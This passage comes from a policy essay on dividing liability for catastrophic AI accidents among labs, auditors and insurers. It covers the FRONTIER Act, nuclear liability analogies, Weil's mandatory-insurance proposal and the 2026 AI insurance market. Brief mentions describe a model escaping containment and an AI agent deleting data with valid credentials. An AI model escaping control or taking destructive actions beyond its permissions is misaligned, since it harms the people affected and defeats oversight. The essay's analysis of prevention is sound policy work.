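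A lab would therefore argue that its auditor, like the employer, was at fault but immune from lawsuits. Victims would compare the auditor to the tobacco companies. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives doesn't settle this dispute. Even for claims of willful misconduct, the only kind it allows against licensed auditors, it tells courts to apply state law unless that law conflicts with federal law. The amount the lab owes for the same catastrophe could then depend on which state's law applied.

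Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence saying that an auditor's immunity doesn't reduce what the lab owes. It may have the chance, because Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. The changes they describe concern state laws, incident reports and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan's summary of 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), but that wouldn't by itself settle how a court should treat an immune auditor's share.

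### When the lab can't pay either

Now suppose the lab can pay only $1,000 million. It pays that amount whether it owes $1,500 million under several liability or $2,000 million under joint and several liability. The auditor adds its $50 million, so victims collect $1,050 million either way and go without the other $950 million. In this example, the choice of rule affects victims only if the lab can pay more than its own $1,500 million share.

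The largest labs could pay for a loss of this size. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, puts the company's funds at $131 billion, about 65 times the loss in the example. But it also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. A lab in that position could be much poorer after a disaster, when customers and investors might leave just as victims sued. A smaller lab could run out of money sooner.

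### Fault, control, prevention and money

The percentages in the example come from fault, but a court or legislature could divide the loss on other principles.

| Principle | Who should pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Each according to its blame | A court must compare two very different mistakes |
| Control over the risk | Mostly the lab, which built the model and chose to release it | The auditor alone controls how hard it searches and what it reports |
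| Cheapest prevention | Whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost | The answer changes from one flaw to the next |
| Ability to pay | The lab, up to what it owns | A rich lab pays for a poor auditor's mistakes |

If the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, the lab should usually pay, because only the lab can repair the model or delay its release. But an auditor that has seen the same flaw at another lab might be able to test for it in a day for $20,000, while the lab would need months and $2 million to discover it. Making the auditor pay would then do more to prevent the next accident, provided its confidentiality agreements let it use what it learned at the other lab. In the accidents during Irregular's tests, either Irregular or its clients could have checked the internet connection at little cost, so this principle is a reason to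 make both pay.

Joint and several liability combines two of the principles, ability to pay and fault. Victims can collect from whichever party is able to pay, and the lab and the auditor then divide the loss between themselves according to fault. Compensating victims first seems fairest, since they had no part in choosing the auditor and couldn't check whether it was insured.

### Placing all liability on the lab

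International nuclear treaties go further and make a plant's operator solely liable to victims of an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. American law has a similar effect, because the operator's insurance also covers other companies that victims might sue. Kierans and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for radiation damage at the maximum insurance the nuclear industry can obtain. They expect the AI industry to resist compulsory federal certification, so they suggest offering a similar cap to developers that obtain it voluntarily. They acknowledge that a cap doesn't limit the damage an accident can do.

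The same approach for AI would make the lab alone liable to victims. Victims could sue one defendant without having to work out from confidential records who missed what. The lab and the auditor couldn't delay payment by blaming each other, and they wouldn't both need to insure against the same disaster. A lab that could afford the damages would also have a strong reason to want a thorough audit, because it would pay for any harm caused by flaws the auditor missed. The lab could write penalties for careless work into its contract with the auditor.

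That last argument fails if the lab can't pay for the whole loss. A lab with $1 billion facing a possible $2 billion loss has no financial reason to care about the second billion, and it may prefer a cheap, lenient auditor. The auditor then needs its own reason to be careful. Suppose $400,000 of extra testing would cut the chance of the accident by one percentage point, saving society $20 million on average. The testing would be worthwhile for an auditor with $50 million at stake, since it would save that auditor $500,000 on average, but an auditor with nothing at stake would save $400,000 by skipping it.

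Nuclear operators are also liable regardless of fault, and applying the same rule to labs could make the worst accidents more likely. As in the earlier comparison of three safety programmes, a lab that would go bankrupt after a disaster has more reason to be careful if having been careful could clear it in court. Ramakrishnan adds that a lab's lawyers could then argue to executives that better testing might one day save the company. Legislators could make the lab the only defendant and still require victims to prove that someone was careless.

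A better compromise would be to make the lab liable for the whole loss but keep the capped, insured auditor liability suggested earlier. If the cap were $50 million in the example, a solvent lab would pay $1.95 billion. If the lab went bankrupt, victims could still collect the auditor's $50 million. The law would also have to stop the lab from indemnifying the auditor.

### Making the insurer do the checking

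Weil would replace the auditor that a lab hires with an insurer that pays for the lab's accidents. The law would require labs to carry liability insurance and would give them no immunity. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and treated customers properly, which it could do without judging any model's safety. The insurer would examine the lab itself or hire specialists, and could make cover conditional on the lab fixing any problems they found.

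The insurer would set the price from what it could observe before any accident, such as the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely the lab deploys its models. Each policy would last a year and cover the whole lab rather than one model. Training a much larger model or publishing a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. The insurer would charge a lab more if it was hard to examine, so the lab could save money by giving outsiders better access.

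Insurance would also make the sharing rule matter again in the example. Suppose the lab that can pay only $1,000 million also has $1,000 million of insurance. Victims would then collect $2,000 million under joint and several liability but only $1,550 million under several liability.

Insurance would also increase the savings from making an accident less likely. If the chance of the accident is 1% a year, halving it saves the uninsured lab $5 million a year on average. With insurance and joint and several liability, the lab and its insurer together stand to lose $1,950 million, so halving the chance saves them $9.75 million a year. But the lab gains from the insurer's share only if the insurer notices the lower risk and reduces the premium.

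If the premium doesn't depend on the lab's precautions, insurance can make the lab less careful. The insurer would pay the full cost of a $500 million accident, so the lab would have less reason to prevent one. Weil therefore wants labs to bear part of every loss. Labs would also choose and pay their insurers, as they now do their auditors. A lenient insurer would eventually have to pay claims for its mistakes, but it might collect premiums for years before an accident exposed them.

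### Evidence that insurers reduce risk

Weil's evidence comes from other industries. Besides backing UL, insurers built the inspection systems for boilers and pressure vessels. They also long refused to cover aircraft unless the aircraft were airworthy and the pilots qualified. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. These cases show that insurers will pay for inspections and research when they expect to pay for accidents.

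The boiler and aircraft examples are weaker evidence that insurance made people safer overall. Better engineering and government rules also improved safety, and the history doesn't separate these causes. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without insurance, and count the care that insured companies stopped taking. Weil himself warns that bearing the risk isn't enough to make an insurer a good checker, and that the insurer also needs enough capital to pay for the losses it covers.

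AI is a harder case for insurers than cars, because car insurers learn from thousands of claims a year, while AI insurers would have only a few labs to learn from. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. So insurers can set a price without past losses, but that price may not reflect which lab is safer.

### What insurers will cover in 2026

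Some AI insurance already involves a kind of audit. Before selling a policy, insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely a system is to make errors, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. But the cover available is small. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, or 2.5% of the loss in the example. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

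Anthropic has told investors much the same thing that insurers say about their own limits. In its IPO filing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, the company warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident. The warning doesn't show how likely such a loss is, because companies going public routinely list many risks, as an expert pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

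Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. The industry could not absorb 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Insurers normally rely on most customers having no accident in a given year, but thousands of businesses may use the same model, so one error could affect them all at once.

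Many insurers are also preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains what each removes from a company's general liability cover:

- CG 40 47 excludes injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI.
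- CG 40 48 excludes only the defamation-type harms, so cover for physical harm remains.
- CG 35 08 excludes injuries and property damage from a separate part of the policy, which covers finished products and completed work.

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing only allows an insurer to use the wording, and few policies seem to contain it so far. AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI but said it had no immediate plans to do so. The broker Marsh opposes the exclusions and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them.

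These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they could also lead to more claims against the labs. If a hospital's software supplier is no longer insured for AI, a patient injured by the software has more reason to sue the lab that built the underlying model.

Many cyber insurers, by contrast, now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI. But *Infosecurity Magazine* warns that a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. It may pay nothing if a company's own AI agent deletes data using valid credentials, because nobody broke in. Bloomberg Law adds that some specialised AI policies cover only a listed model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems the customer can't explain. Excluding unexplainable systems could rule out nearly every frontier model. A law requiring labs to have insurance would therefore have to specify what the policy must cover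 and for how much.

Weil and the insurers explain the shortage of cover differently. Weil thinks labs have little reason to insure against harms too large for them ever to pay for, so a legal requirement would create the missing demand. Lewin-Smith says labs already want cover that insurers don't offer. If he is right, requiring billions of dollars of cover could stop labs from operating, or officials might lower the requirement until it had little effect. Weil would accept some slowdown, since he thinks a lab that can't afford its premium should change its plans. That makes sense if the premium reflects the danger the lab poses, but less so if it mainly reflects how little insurers know about the risk.

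### Losses too large to insure

Weil accepts that private insurance can't cover the worst disasters. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. An insurer couldn't pay for such a loss either, so it would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep government oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. He also suggests three ways to extend liability beyond what insurance can cover.

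One option is to make every frontier lab pay part of the cost of a catastrophe at any of them, as the Price-Anderson Act does with nuclear reactor operators. In the example with the poorer lab and no insurance, ten other labs could cover the missing $950 million by paying $95 million each. Each would then have a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But a lab can't inspect its rivals' confidential models, and careful labs would pay for careless ones. This would work better if all the labs had to accept the same strict audits.

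Another option is a public backstop, in which the government pays part of an extreme loss. The US backstop for terrorism limits total insurance payments to $100 billion a year. Congress could choose a higher limit for AI, though the COVID-19 estimate is 160 times that amount. A backstop would compensate victims, but it wouldn't make labs more careful unless they paid premiums that depended on their safety.

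The most promising option for prevention is to award punitive damages after near misses. Suppose a model escapes and does little harm, but the incident had a 1% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. A court could order the lab to pay $2 billion on top of compensation. The lab would still be able to pay, because the catastrophe hadn't happened. But the chance is hard to estimate, and the award would fall to $200 million if the court put the chance at 0.1%. Such awards would also give labs a strong reason to hide near misses, so incident reports would need to be compulsory.

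Part of Weil's case for insurance holds without these additions. He argues that the precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, also make catastrophes less likely, citing the weak containment in the Hugging Face breach. The argument is convincing for escaped models, which can cause many small accidents before a large one, but less so for biological weapons, where an insurer may have no smaller losses to learn from before the first disaster.
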